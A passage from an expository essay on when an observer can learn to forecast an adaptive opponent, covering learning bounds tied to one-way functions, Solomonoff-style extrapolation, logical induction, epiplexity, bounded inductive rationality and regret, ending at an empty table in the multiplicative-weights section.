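The left side is Eve's total extra surprise. It is the sum of her extra surprises in each round, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it. The extra surprise in a round, averaged over Bob's possible moves, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Alice's forecast and Eve's. This divergence is never negative, so errors in different rounds cannot cancel out. Over m rounds, the average divergence is at most s/m bits.

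Two standard inequalities turn this into a statement about Eve's forecasts. By Pinsker's inequality, two forecasts more than ε apart have a divergence of more than 2ε²/ln 2 bits, or about 2.9ε². By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages a can exceed b with probability at most a/b. So if we choose one of the m rounds at random, the probability that Eve's forecast misses Alice's by more than ε is at most

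(s/m) · (ln 2)/(2ε²).

This falls to δ once m reaches about 0.35·s/(ε²δ). For a 128-bit secret with ε = δ = 0.1, Eve needs about 44,400 rounds.

The number of rounds Eve needs depends on the entropy of Bob's secret, which can be much smaller than the secret's length. If Bob picks his 128-bit key from a list of a thousand equally likely passwords, the key has only about 10 bits of entropy, and Eve needs about 3,500 rounds.

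The bound limits the total surprise but not when it comes. Suppose Bob shows heads in every round except 128 secretly chosen ones, in each of which he shows one new bit of his key. Eve can only guess in those rounds, but they make up just 0.3% of 44,400 rounds. If the stakes are the same in every round, she can ignore them. But an opponent could save its secret for the few rounds with the highest stakes, and a forecaster with an excellent record would then fail in those rounds.

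Naor and Rothblum reached a similar bound in a different way. Before each round, their Eve checks whether nearly all the weight lies on secrets that imply almost the same forecast. If so, she adopts one of these secrets and stops. Otherwise, the next move lowers the entropy of the secret by at least ε²δ/32 on average, because it helps her tell the remaining secrets apart. The entropy starts at s bits or less, so Eve can stop after on the order of s/(ε²δ²) rounds. They also prove that some processes require on the order of s/ε + 1/δ rounds, whatever method Eve uses.

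### When the observer must be efficient

An efficient Eve cannot keep a weight for each of 2¹²⁸ secrets, and if one-way functions exist, no other efficient method works against every Bob. Bob can use his secret as the seed of a pseudorandom generator and send the next bits of its output each round. Alice, who knows the seed, can compute every message, while an efficient Eve can do no better than guess.

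Naor and Rothblum prove the converse as well. If one-way functions do not exist, an efficient Eve can learn to forecast every efficient Bob. (In the exact statement, a one-way function only has to be hard to invert for infinitely many input sizes.)

The method replaces the weights with samples. Without one-way functions, Eve can invert Bob's program, as the previous section described, and draw a candidate secret and coin flips that together could have produced the public record. Secrets that explain the record well come up more often, in nearly the same proportions as the weights that an Eve with unlimited computing power would assign.

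Eve then checks whether the candidates agree about the next move. For each candidate, she generates possible next moves and uses a second inverter to guess whether each move came from that candidate or from the average of all candidates. If she is right barely more than half the time, the candidate's forecast must be close to the average. This works because, if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient test can tell two efficiently generated distributions apart almost as well as their statistical distance allows. Once most candidates pass the test, Eve picks one and forecasts with it.

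This test is less precise than an exact calculation. It reliably rejects a candidate whose forecast is at least ε/2 from the average, but it reliably accepts only candidates within ε²/36. With ε = 0.1, these distances are 0.05 and about 0.0003. Eve may therefore keep watching while the candidates differ by little more than 0.0003, when she learns very little from each new move. This raises the guaranteed number of rounds to the order of s/(ε⁴δ²).

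### Forecasting without knowing the program

An observer rarely has the other agent's program, as Naor and Rothblum's Eve does. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, showed that she can do without it. If one-way functions do not exist, a single efficient algorithm learns every efficient adaptively changing distribution, and it needs fewer rounds than the earlier method. The table compares the guarantees for a 128-bit secret with ε = δ = 0.1, leaving out constant factors:

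| Learner | Knows Bob's program | Order of the number of rounds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naor and Rothblum, unlimited computation | Yes | s/(ε²δ²) | 1,280,000 |
| Naor and Rothblum, efficient | Yes | s/(ε⁴δ²) | 128,000,000 |
| Hirahara and Nanashima, efficient | No | s/(ε²δ) | 128,000 |

Both efficient learners require that one-way functions do not exist. The omitted constants can be large. In the proof for Naor and Rothblum's efficient learner, the constant is about 830,000, which would raise 128 million rounds to about 10¹⁴. These numbers are upper bounds, so we can use them to compare the guarantees but not to estimate how many rounds a learner would need to forecast a particular Bob.

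The new learner also chooses its prediction round differently, by picking a number between 1 and m at random. It watches until that round and then makes its forecast. Hirahara and Nanashima point out that Eve does not need to use her knowledge of Bob's program to decide when to stop, because a short secret can cause large surprises in only a small fraction of the rounds, and a randomly chosen round is unlikely to be one of them. Naor and Rothblum had argued that she does, because Bob might ignore his secret for thousands of rounds before he starts to use it. Such a Bob does surprise Eve when he starts, but she is unlikely to be forecasting in that round.

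Their result also shows that hiding its program gives an agent no lasting protection if secure generators don't exist. Naor and Eylon Yogev had studied this kind of problem for Bloom filters, compact data structures that test whether an item belongs to a set and sometimes wrongly answer yes. They showed that, without one-way functions, an efficient attacker who knows the filter's program can find an item that triggers a wrong yes. A secret program might still have been safe, but Hirahara and Nanashima ruled that out by constructing one attacker that works against every such program, in time polynomial in the time it took to generate the program. An agent whose generator is secure loses no protection by publishing its program, as the first section explained.

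### Universal extrapolation

An observer who doesn't know the program can treat it as part of the secret. This idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, which addresses the problem of repeatedly predicting the next bit of a growing sequence. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) explains that the theory bases its solution on computability. Anything a program can generate counts as a possible pattern, and shorter programs get more weight.

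Each program's weight is the probability that random coin flips would produce it when read as input by a universal computer, a machine that can run any program. A program of d bits has weight 2⁻ᵈ, so one that is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. The forecaster considers all programs whose output begins with the moves seen so far, and gives each possible next move a probability proportional to the total weight of the programs that print it next.

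The argument about surprise applies here too. If d bits are enough to describe Bob's program and his secret together, the mixture gives every sequence at least about 2⁻ᵈ times its true probability. The total extra surprise is then on the order of d bits, and the forecaster needs on the order of d/(ε²δ) rounds. The table's figure of 128,000 rounds is based only on the secret's length, because the program's length stays fixed as s grows. In practice the program can matter more than the secret. A 1,000-byte program adds 8,000 bits to a 128-bit secret, which raises the number of rounds from 128,000 to about 8 million.

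No algorithm can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, because some programs run forever and no general procedure identifies them. Hirahara and Nanashima therefore stop each program after t steps. It is then easy to generate a sequence from the mixture by flipping t coins and running the result as a program, but difficult to generate one that continues a given record. Sampling until a sequence matches the record by chance would take around 2ᵈ attempts if Bob's moves are deterministic. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also notes that conditioning such a universal distribution on the past is hard if one-way functions exist, even though sampling from it is easy.

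Universal extrapolation, introduced in the previous section, closes this gap by inverting the universal computer. It samples a program that could have printed the record, with approximately the right probability, and continues running it. Impagliazzo and Levin gave few details of the method, and Hirahara and Nanashima later supplied a formal definition and two proofs.

An agent that has to act should draw several continuations, since each is only a sample of what may happen next. Suppose Bob will show heads with probability 2/3. A matcher who draws one continuation and copies it shows heads two thirds of the time and is right with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, so it wins an average of 1/9 per round. If it draws many continuations and plays the more common move, it is right with probability 2/3 and wins an average of 1/3. Hirahara and Nanashima prove more generally that if an agent could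 choose a nearly optimal action by drawing freely from the true distribution of the next outcome, it can choose one almost as good by drawing from universal extrapolation instead.

An observer who could forecast every efficient agent could also detect hidden patterns, in the sense of telling how far a typical string of moves can be compressed. As *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) notes, this follows from Liu and Pass's result about Kolmogorov complexity. Compression here is measured by time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a given time.

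### Secrets that the guarantee does not cover

These results hold on average over Bob's possible secrets. For an individual secret, the running time of Hirahara and Nanashima's learner depends on the secret's computational depth, which is roughly how many bits longer the shortest program that prints the secret becomes if it must run fast. The running time can grow exponentially with the depth, but the number of rounds Eve has to watch does not.

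A secret made of coin flips is almost never deep, because no program much shorter than the secret can print it, however long the program runs. More generally, the probability that an efficient process produces a string halves with each additional bit of depth beyond a small allowance. A 128-bit secret taken from the end of an enormously long calculation could be deep, because a short program describes the calculation but there may be no short program that prints the result quickly. An agent that obtained such a secret might be unpredictable even if one-way functions do not exist.

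No one knows how to remove this dependence on depth. Hirahara and Nanashima explain that the usual kind of proof cannot remove it, even under the stronger assumption that every problem in NP (the problems whose solutions are easy to check) is easy on typical inputs.

The survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* reports that the two researchers removed the dependence in 2026. Their new theorem instead assumes that an efficient randomised algorithm can estimate the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of every string, including the hardest ones. Under this assumption, some efficient forecaster works for every process with a short description, not just for typical ones.

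In the proof, the forecaster divides the record into blocks. It gives the candidate programs all the earlier blocks as input and requires them to reproduce only the beginning of the current block. A direct search for programs that print the whole record could take exponential time, because the depth of the record can be as large as the description of the process. The depths of the blocks, each measured given the earlier ones, add up to little more than the depth of the whole record, so when there are many blocks, most are shallow enough for an efficient search.

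When each move is one bit, the bound for this forecaster is on the order of s/(ε⁶δ⁵) rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. With s = 128 and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 13 trillion rounds, compared with 128,000 for the average-case learner. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* lists as an open problem whether s/(ε²δ) rounds are enough for this forecaster too.

### Agents that remain easy to forecast

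If one-way functions exist, as cryptographers believe, no efficient observer can forecast every efficient agent, though it may still forecast many of them. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* similarly notes that the practical success of machine learning does not contradict the impossibility results, which concern learners that must handle every pattern a small circuit can compute. Nobody has shown that the learning algorithms in use can do this.

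An observer can learn to forecast an agent whose behaviour is repetitive. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) presents efficient predictors for sequences that a short list of copying instructions can build. For example, if a player alternates heads and tails for about a million rounds, we can build the sequence by writing HT and doubling it 19 times. For infinite sequences whose complexity, measured in a similar way, grows only like a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds, the number of mistakes also grows only like a power of that logarithm. The running time is close to proportional to the number of rounds.

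These predictors can work without being given the agent's rule in advance, but only if the rule produces visible repetitions in the agent's moves. A cryptographic generator produces none that they could exploit.

### From watching to playing

Eve only watches until she makes her forecast. Bob may respond to Alice, but nothing Eve computes affects what he does. A player in a repeated game, however, bases moves on its forecasts. Those moves become part of the record, and the opponent can respond to them.

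Menuhin and Naor faced this difficulty in their card game, in which a guesser tries to name the next card that a dealer with little memory will draw. One-way functions would protect the dealer against efficient guessers. Without them, one would expect an efficient guesser to succeed by inverting the dealer's program, as Eve inverts Bob's, and naming the most likely next card.

They explain that this works for a single turn, but the computation required grows if the guesser does it in every turn. Once the dealer can respond to the guesses, the record in the second turn depends partly on the guesser's own inverter. The guesser then needs a second inverter for the combined process of the dealer and the first inverter, and an even slower one for the third turn. Suppose, for illustration, that inverting a program takes the square of the program's running time. If the dealer runs in n steps, the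 first inverter takes n² steps, the second n⁴ and the tenth n¹⁰²⁴. Each inverter is also only approximately correct, and its errors carry over to later ones. The exploiting player in Hubáček and colleagues' proof for matching pennies avoids this problem because it uses a forecast in only one round.

Menuhin and Naor leave open whether the dealer's protection depends on one-way functions. If one-way functions don't exist, an efficient observer that only watches could forecast an efficient agent in most rounds. Nobody has shown that an efficient player could profit from such forecasts round after round against an opponent that responds to its moves.

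## What should an agent believe and do about moves it cannot compute in time?

An agent that cannot forecast its opponent must still choose a move each round, and may have to decide how much a bet on the opponent's next move is worth. In Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of rational choice, an agent assigns a probability to each possible outcome and chooses the option with the highest expected payoff. This works for coin flips but fails for moves that follow from a known rule and would take too long to compute.

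*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) illustrates the problem with a bet. One option pays 1 if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is 1, and nothing otherwise. The other pays 0.6 for certain. Nobody can work out the digit in a realistic time, so it seems sensible to treat it like a coin flip, value the first option at 0.5, and take the 0.6.

A Bayesian agent cannot reason this way. By the laws of probability, if one claim implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. If the digit is 1, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, so any true claim, including 1 + 1 = 2, implies it. The agent must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, so the only advice left is to compute the digit and choose accordingly.

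*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) repairs standard decision theory by letting the agent give probabilities to "impossible" states, such as one in which a composite number is prime, and by counting computation against its utility. This gives value to some information the standard theory treats as worthless. Suppose a secret lies in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. The first 20 digits reveal nothing about the secret, but they reduce the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million. A leak of half the seed would help a forecaster in the same way. But the approach takes the agent's probabilities as given, so it does not explain which probabilities are reasonable for a move nobody has computed.

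### Setting prices on uncomputed moves

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) answers that question with an imaginary stock market. Every day, a reasoner posts a price for each mathematical claim, such as "this program shows heads in round 1,000". A share in the claim pays \$1 if the claim is true, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems, which settles some of the claims. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at the posted prices.

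A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks a limited sum until the proof appears, and after that gains 50 cents a day. Garrabrant and colleagues call a market a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit it.

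This single condition determines what to believe about unpredictable moves. A sequence of claims, one for each day, is pseudorandom with frequency p if every efficient rule for selecting infinitely many of them picks out a set in which a fraction p is true in the long run. This must hold even for rules that use the market's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for such a sequence, the price of the nth claim on day n converges to p.

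The case p = 1/2 shows the idea behind the theorem. Suppose the price keeps returning to 45 cents or less. A trader can buy one share at that price, wait until the slow process settles the claim, and then look for the next cheap share. The trader is choosing claims by an efficient selection rule, so half of its shares pay \$1. It gains at least 5 cents per share on average and never has more than one share at risk, so its profits grow without limit. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep making this mistake. A trader who sells shares similarly rules out prices that stay too high.

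An opponent might, for example, show heads in round n whenever the 2ⁿth binary digit of π is 1. If no efficient rule can pick out digits that are more often 1 than 0, the price on day n of heads in round n approaches 50 cents as n grows. The price for a given round moves to \$1 or zero much later, when someone has computed the digit. The opponent's rule is public and deterministic, so the 50% comes only from a lack of time to compute the digit.

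When the moves do follow a pattern that can be computed efficiently, the prices come to reflect it. Suppose a slow program shows heads in every tenth round, although nobody can prove this in general. We could verify each of these moves by running the program, but this takes longer and longer. The price of heads in these rounds still approaches \$1, long before the program finishes running.

Garrabrant and colleagues build such a market by combining a growing list of traders into one, with a weight and a budget for each. Every day, their algorithm searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most a tiny amount, whichever claims turn out to be true. Such prices exist because traders may change their orders only gradually as prices change. This requirement also handles claims that refer to their own price, such as "My price today is below 50 cents." Below 50 cents the claim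 is true, so traders want to buy, and at 50 cents or more it is false, so they want to sell. Because they must adjust their orders gradually, there is a price in between at which they do neither. An opponent who shows heads only when the forecast for heads is below 50% poses the same problem.

The theorem gives the right belief about a pseudorandom move but not the day the market will reach it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function bounds how long a logical inductor needs before its prices for provable claims come close to \$1, because one could use such a function to decide which claims are provable. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the market would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as a theoretical model not meant for practical use.

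### How random a sequence looks to a bounded observer

Logical induction deals with one fixed sequence of claims. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead considers a source that could produce many sequences, and measures how random they look to an observer with limited time.

The observer wants a program P that runs within a time limit T and gives a probability to each possible sequence X. A longer program can describe more of the pattern, but it has to earn its length by making the sequence less surprising. The best program minimises

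|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average surprise that remains. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program the epiplexity of the source, short for "epistemic complexity". It measures how much structure the observer can learn. The remaining surprise is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what the observer cannot predict.

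For a pseudorandom generator that stretches k bits into n, they prove that the output has time-bounded entropy of more than n − 2 − nε(k) for an observer limited to polynomial time, where ε(k) is the negligible advantage an efficient test might have. The epiplexity is at most c + nε(k) for some constant c. Ordinary entropy, which assumes unlimited computation, is only k bits.

The table applies these measures to a million moves. The last row assumes that the generator is secure, and the figures leave out small constants:

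| Source of the moves | Ordinary entropy, in bits | Time-bounded entropy, in bits | What an efficient observer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Almost nothing |
| Alternating heads and tails, random start | 1 | 1 | A very short rule |
| 256-bit shift register with public taps | 256 | 256 | The taps and a short rule |
| Cryptographic generator with a 256-bit seed | 256 | about 1,000,000 | Almost nothing |

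The best efficient model of the cryptographic generator is essentially a model of coin tosses, so an observer gains almost nothing by studying a longer record.

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. One of their methods uses the area between the network's loss during training and its final loss. On a secure generator's moves, the loss would stay at about 1 bit per move, so this area would be close to zero. But a flat loss curve does not prove that the moves are unpredictable, because the network may have failed to learn a pattern as simple as a shift register's.

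### Agents that follow hypotheses which keep their promises

An agent can have reasonable probabilities and still not know what to do. To maximise its expected payoff, it needs to know what reward each option would bring, including the options it will not take. It never observes the rewards of those options, so the probabilities a logical inductor assigns to claims about them need not be sensible. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore build their theory only on the rewards an agent receives.

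In each round, their agent chooses from a set of options and estimates the reward, then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis has the same form as an agent. It recommends an option and promises a reward. In the bet on π, one hypothesis might be "take the sure 0.6 and expect 0.6" and another "take the digit and expect 0.9". The agent considers a given set of hypotheses, such as all those a program can compute within a certain time.

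A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, meets two conditions. The first is that it does not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If eₜ is its estimate in round t and rₜ the reward it receives, then

(1/T) Σₜ (eₜ − rₜ)

must end up at or below zero as the number of rounds T grows, apart from an error that shrinks to nothing.

The second condition, coverage, applies to every hypothesis in the set. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round in which the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. It may do this a finite number of times without giving a reason. If it rejects the hypothesis infinitely often, it needs evidence from a test set M, a set of rounds in which the agent chose the option that the hypothesis recommended. If hₜ is the promised reward, the hypothesis has the record

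Σ (rₜ − hₜ), summed over the rounds of M so far.

This record, measured at the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis, must fall without limit. The agent therefore has to keep testing the hypothesis, and the total by which results fall short of the hypothesis's promises has to keep growing.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and one that always estimates 1 never rejects anything. To meet both, an agent must estimate at least as much reward as any hypothesis reliably delivers, and then earn that much.

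Oesterheld and colleagues explain why an agent can't simply do without promises and follow whichever hypothesis has earned the highest average reward. Suppose each round offers several numbers and the agent receives the one it picks. The best policy is to take the largest. A rival policy takes the smallest number above 1/2, if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent happens to test the best policy only when every number is below 1/2, and the rival only when some are above, the rival will appear better. Promises avoid this problem because the agent compares the reward from each hypothesis with what that hypothesis promised for that particular round.

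### The bet on π and the adversarial offer

Suppose an agent repeatedly faces the bet on π, where round t's bet is on the 2ᵗth binary digit. It can always take a sure payment instead. Nobody knows whether anyone can guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps, so we have to assume that the agent cannot.

If the sure payment is 0.6, the hypothesis "take the sure payment and expect 0.6" predicts the reward exactly in every test. Its record therefore stays at zero, and a BRIA can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is then at least 0.6, and because the agent does not overestimate, it must also earn at least 0.6 on average. The digits pay only 0.5 on average, so it must take the sure payment in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

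If the sure payment is 0.4, consider the hypothesis "take the digit and expect 0.49". Tests of it earn about 0.01 more than expected on average, so its record rises, and the agent's own estimate must eventually reach at least 0.49. The same argument works for every number below 0.5. The agent must therefore earn at least 0.5 on average, which requires taking the digit almost always.

When the agent tests the hypothesis "take the digit and expect 0.9", the reward falls short of 0.9 by about 0.4 per test. The agent can reject the hypothesis but must keep testing it, though less and less often.

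The same reasoning handles a problem that seems to have no consistent answer under standard theory. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, option A always pays 1/2, while option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this same problem and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent is deterministic and knows every logical truth, including its own choice. Whichever option it is going to choose, the other pays more, so it should choose the other.

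A BRIA avoids this contradiction because it never relies on the reward B would have given. It receives 1/2 when it chooses A and 0 when it chooses B. Following the hypothesis "take A and expect 1/2" always yields the expected reward, so by the same argument as before, the agent learns to choose A in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build a BRIA by holding an auction every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder determines the agent's action, and the winning bid becomes the agent's estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, so even one that has lost everything can eventually bid again.

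The table shows three rounds of the bet on π against a sure 0.6. The cautious hypothesis takes the sure payment and promises 0.6, and the bold one takes the digit and promises 0.9. Both start with a wealth of 1, and the table leaves out allowances:

| Round | Cautious bid | Bold bid | Winner | Reward | Bold hypothesis's wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Bold | 1 | 1.1 |
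| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Bold | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Cautious | 0.6 | 0.2 |

From round 3 on, the bold hypothesis can win again only after its allowances have raised its wealth above 0.6. Since it loses wealth on average each time it wins, the agent tests it less and less often.

Each hypothesis's total allowance must grow without bound over time, and the combined allowance per round for all hypotheses must average out to zero in the long run. For example, hypothesis i can receive an allowance of n⁻¹i⁻² in round n.

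The first requirement ensures coverage. When the agent rejects a hypothesis, the hypothesis has less wealth than it promises, and so less than 1. Without its losses in tests, its wealth would be at least the total of its allowances, which grows without limit, so the losses must grow without limit too.

The second requirement prevents overestimation. No hypothesis can bid more than its wealth, so total wealth never becomes negative. All wealth comes from allowances and rewards, and the winning bids are the agent's estimates. The sum of the estimates can therefore exceed the sum of the rewards by no more than the allowances given so far. With the allowance n⁻¹i⁻², these add up to at most about 24 units over a million rounds.

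Keeping the total so low can greatly delay hypotheses further down the list. Suppose some hypothesis reliably earns 1/2 and keeps bidding that amount. The tenth hypothesis then needs a wealth of 1/2 before it can compete, and with an allowance of 1/(100n) in round n, this takes more than 10²¹ rounds. An allowance of n^(−1/2)i⁻² also meets both requirements and shortens the wait to about 660 rounds, but the agent may then overestimate its rewards by a total of up to about 3,300 units in a million rounds, or 0.0033 per round.

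The agent has to simulate its hypotheses, so it needs more time than they do. If each hypothesis takes on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the auction takes on the order of g(t)·q(t) steps, where q can be any easily computed function that grows without limit, however slowly. The agent can start with a few hypotheses and gradually add more.

An agent needs some more computing time than its hypotheses. If it ran only as fast as they do, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow this recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis. Unless its own estimate was already 1 in nearly every round, it would reject the hypothesis infinitely often without any evidence. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that no agent can be a BRIA for all hypotheses computable within its own time limit.

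### What such an agent is sure to earn

The argument about the sure payment generalizes. Suppose that in every round t the agent can efficiently find an option and compute a lower bound Lₜ on what that option pays if chosen. If a BRIA covers all efficient hypotheses, its average payoff in the long run is then at least the average of the Lₜ. So if it can always decline to bet, nobody can keep extracting money from it with a series of bad bets.

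Unpredictable payoffs have no such floor, and a bet on a digit of π can always pay 0. For these, Oesterheld and colleagues use a notion of randomness named after Richard von Mises, Abraham Wald and Alonzo Church, and add a time limit. Let y₁, y₂, … be a sequence of payoffs and μ₁, μ₂, … their supposed means. The sequence is random relative to the time limit h(t) if, for every infinite set S of rounds that a program can select within on the order of h(t) steps per round,

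(1/|S_T|) Σ (yₜ − μₜ) → 0 as T → ∞,

where S_T contains the selected rounds up to round T, and the sum runs over these rounds. The program has to decide whether to select a round before it sees the payoff, but it can use everything else the agent knows by then.

Strict alternation between 0 and 1 has the right average for a fair coin, but it fails this test because a program can select every second round. A sequence of fair coin flips passes with probability 1. The test is fairly weak, but Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a version of their result for Schnorr randomness, a stricter notion under which no efficient betting scheme can win an unlimited amount from the sequence.

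They prove that if some option's payoffs are random in this sense, with efficiently computable means μₜ, a BRIA that runs within the time limit h(t) earns at least the average of these means in the long run. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises μₜ − ε. If the agent rejected this hypothesis infinitely often, it would have to test it infinitely often. The agent's own program selects the test rounds within the time limit, so the payoffs in these rounds average out to their means. The hypothesis would then beat its promise by about ε per test and its record would rise, but the agent can keep rejecting it only if its record falls. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least μₜ − ε in all but finitely many rounds, and since the agent does not overestimate, it must earn at least that much too.

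The theorem has to use the agent's time limit, not the shorter one for its hypotheses. If the agent could predict payoffs that its hypotheses could not, it might test an option only in rounds when that option has a low payoff. It could then use those results to reject a good hypothesis.

### Matching pennies against unpredictable moves

To apply this to matching pennies, let a win count as 1 and a loss as 0. Suppose a BRIA plays the matcher and the opponent's moves are random with mean 1/2 relative to the agent's computing time. "Show heads" then has random payoffs with mean 1/2, so the theorem guarantees the agent an average of at least 1/2, or 0 in the original payoffs.

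The agent cannot earn more than this either. If it shows heads in infinitely many rounds, the opponent shows heads in half of them, because the agent's own program selects those rounds. The same is true for tails. Every deterministic player with this much computing time earns 1/2, including one that always shows heads.

A BRIA does better than such a player only if it has an alternative to playing. It learns to sit out almost always if sitting out a round gives a sure 0.55, and to play if sitting out gives 0.45. It also learns to use any bias in the opponent's moves. If 60% of the moves are heads but otherwise unpredictable, it learns to show heads almost always and earns an average of 0.6 per round.

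An opponent with a fixed seed does not meet the theorem's condition, even if its generator is secure. For a 256-bit seed, one of the agent's efficient hypotheses contains the generator and the correct seed. This hypothesis recommends the winning move in every round and promises a reward of 1, which the move always earns. In an endless game, a BRIA would therefore learn to win almost every round.

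This is consistent with the generator being secure, because the agent would need far too long to win. On any list of all 256-bit seeds, at least half have at least 2²⁵⁵ − 1 others before them, so even with the faster allowance above, a typical opponent is safe for more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rounds. No other choice of allowances could reduce this to a realistic number, since an efficient agent that won so soon would have broken the generator. Cryptographers avoid the issue by letting the seed grow with the length of the game. Likewise, an opponent can remain unpredictable for ever only if it keeps adding to its secret or uses a rule that takes more time to compute than the agent has.

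### Guarantees in the limit and for the present round

The fixed seed shows that we may learn little about a game of realistic length from a guarantee about the limit. The guaranteed success can come after more rounds than any player will live to play, and an agent can play badly for the first million rounds and still be a BRIA. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this limitation and argue that no theory could specify the right odds for a single mathematical question from the start. The auction does give a finite bound on total overestimation, but how soon the agent finds a good hypothesis depends on where that hypothesis comes on the list.

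A BRIA also considers only the reward in the present round, which can reduce its average reward against an opponent who responds to its moves. Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, with payoffs divided by 5 so that they lie between 0 and 1, against an opponent that always copies the agent's previous move. An agent that always cooperates earns 0.6 per round. Now suppose one of the BRIA's hypotheses is "defect, and expect 1 if you cooperated last time and 0.2 if you defected". The reward it promises is correct in every round, so a BRIA has to earn as much on average as the hypothesis promises. Cooperating always earns less than that, by 0.4 after a round of cooperation and by 0.2 after a round of defection. The agent therefore learns to defect almost always, and its average reward falls to 0.2.

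This follows from the criterion itself, so more computing time would not help. The opponent in this example is also easy to forecast. A later section explains why two BRIAs that play each other can still learn to cooperate.

### Should a rational agent have to randomise?

The auction is deterministic, so in matching pennies an opponent who can run a copy of the agent wins every round. The agent still satisfies both conditions, because tests cannot show that any hypothesis would have done better. If the agent flipped a coin the opponent could not see, it would win half the rounds.

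Many learning theorists would therefore judge an agent by its regret, which it can keep low against any opponent if it has independent random bits. Without them, low regret is sometimes impossible. A deterministic agent that chooses option A in a fraction q of its Simplified Adversarial Offers earns q/2 on average. If the payoffs had stayed the same, always choosing A would have earned 1/2 on average and always choosing B would have earned q. The agent's average regret is the larger of these amounts minus q/2, which is at least 1/4 for every q. Regret is lowest at q = 1/2, where the agent earns 1/4 per round, whereas a BRIA earns 1/2 per round and has twice as much regret.

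Oesterheld and colleagues object to making randomisation a requirement of rationality because they think a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the agent's situation, and some conceivable agents lack independent random bits. They concede that artificial agents almost always have access to them in practice. To predict a program that randomises, an adversary would need its source code, the exact state of the machine, and the exact content of any video stream or hardware random-number generator that feeds it.

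They also object that low regret can require low rewards, even for an agent that can randomise. In one of their examples, an agent chooses the first of two options with probability p, and the payoffs depend on p. The first option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more than the first. An agent that always chooses the first option earns 3/4 but has a regret of 1/4, because the second would have paid 1. An agent that always chooses the second has no regret but earns only 1/4.

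This example is a good argument against using regret to measure rationality when payoffs depend on the agent's probabilities, but neither of its two agents randomises, so it is not an argument against flipping coins. In matching pennies against an opponent who can copy the agent's program, an agent that flips a coin the opponent cannot see wins half the rounds on average. A criterion that an agent can meet while losing every round leaves out something a player should care about.

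The BRIA framework can let an agent flip a coin without requiring it to. Suppose the agent has a third option, "flip a coin and show the result". If the opponent has to move before seeing the coin, this option wins with probability 1/2 whatever the opponent knows about the agent's program. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that their guarantee for unpredictable payoffs also holds, with probability 1, for payoffs that are truly random and independent. A BRIA with this third option therefore learns to win at least half the rounds, even against an opponent who can run a copy of its program.

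## What does low regret guarantee against an opponent that cannot be forecast?

A learner with its own random bits can keep its regret low against any sequence of moves that the opponent has fixed in advance, even one computed with a cryptographic generator or designed to be as difficult as possible for the learner. The guarantee only requires that the learner's play does not change the sequence. The next section covers opponents that react.

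The first section measured regret against the best single move. We can instead compare the learner with a list of N forecasters, which are programs that each guess the next move from the record so far. Regret is then the learner's expected number of mistakes minus the number made by the best forecaster on the list. "Always heads" and "always tails" are two such forecasters. Others might count streaks or run a neural network.

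### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

The standard way to combine forecasters is the multiplicative-weights algorithm. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, trace it to papers from 1994 and 1997 and note that it is still widely used. It works as follows:

1. Give every forecaster a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick a forecaster at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and make the guess it recommends.
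3. After seeing the opponent's move, multiply the weight of every forecaster that guessed wrong by e^(−η), where η is a positive number that sets the speed of learning. Leave the other weights as they are, and go back to step 2.

Take three forecasters and an opponent who alternates heads and tails. The "switch" forecaster begins with heads and then always guesses the opposite of the opponent's last move. In this example, each mistake halves a forecaster's weight, and the table shows the weights at the start of each round:

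| Round | Opponent's move | Always heads | Always tails | Switch | Learner's chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
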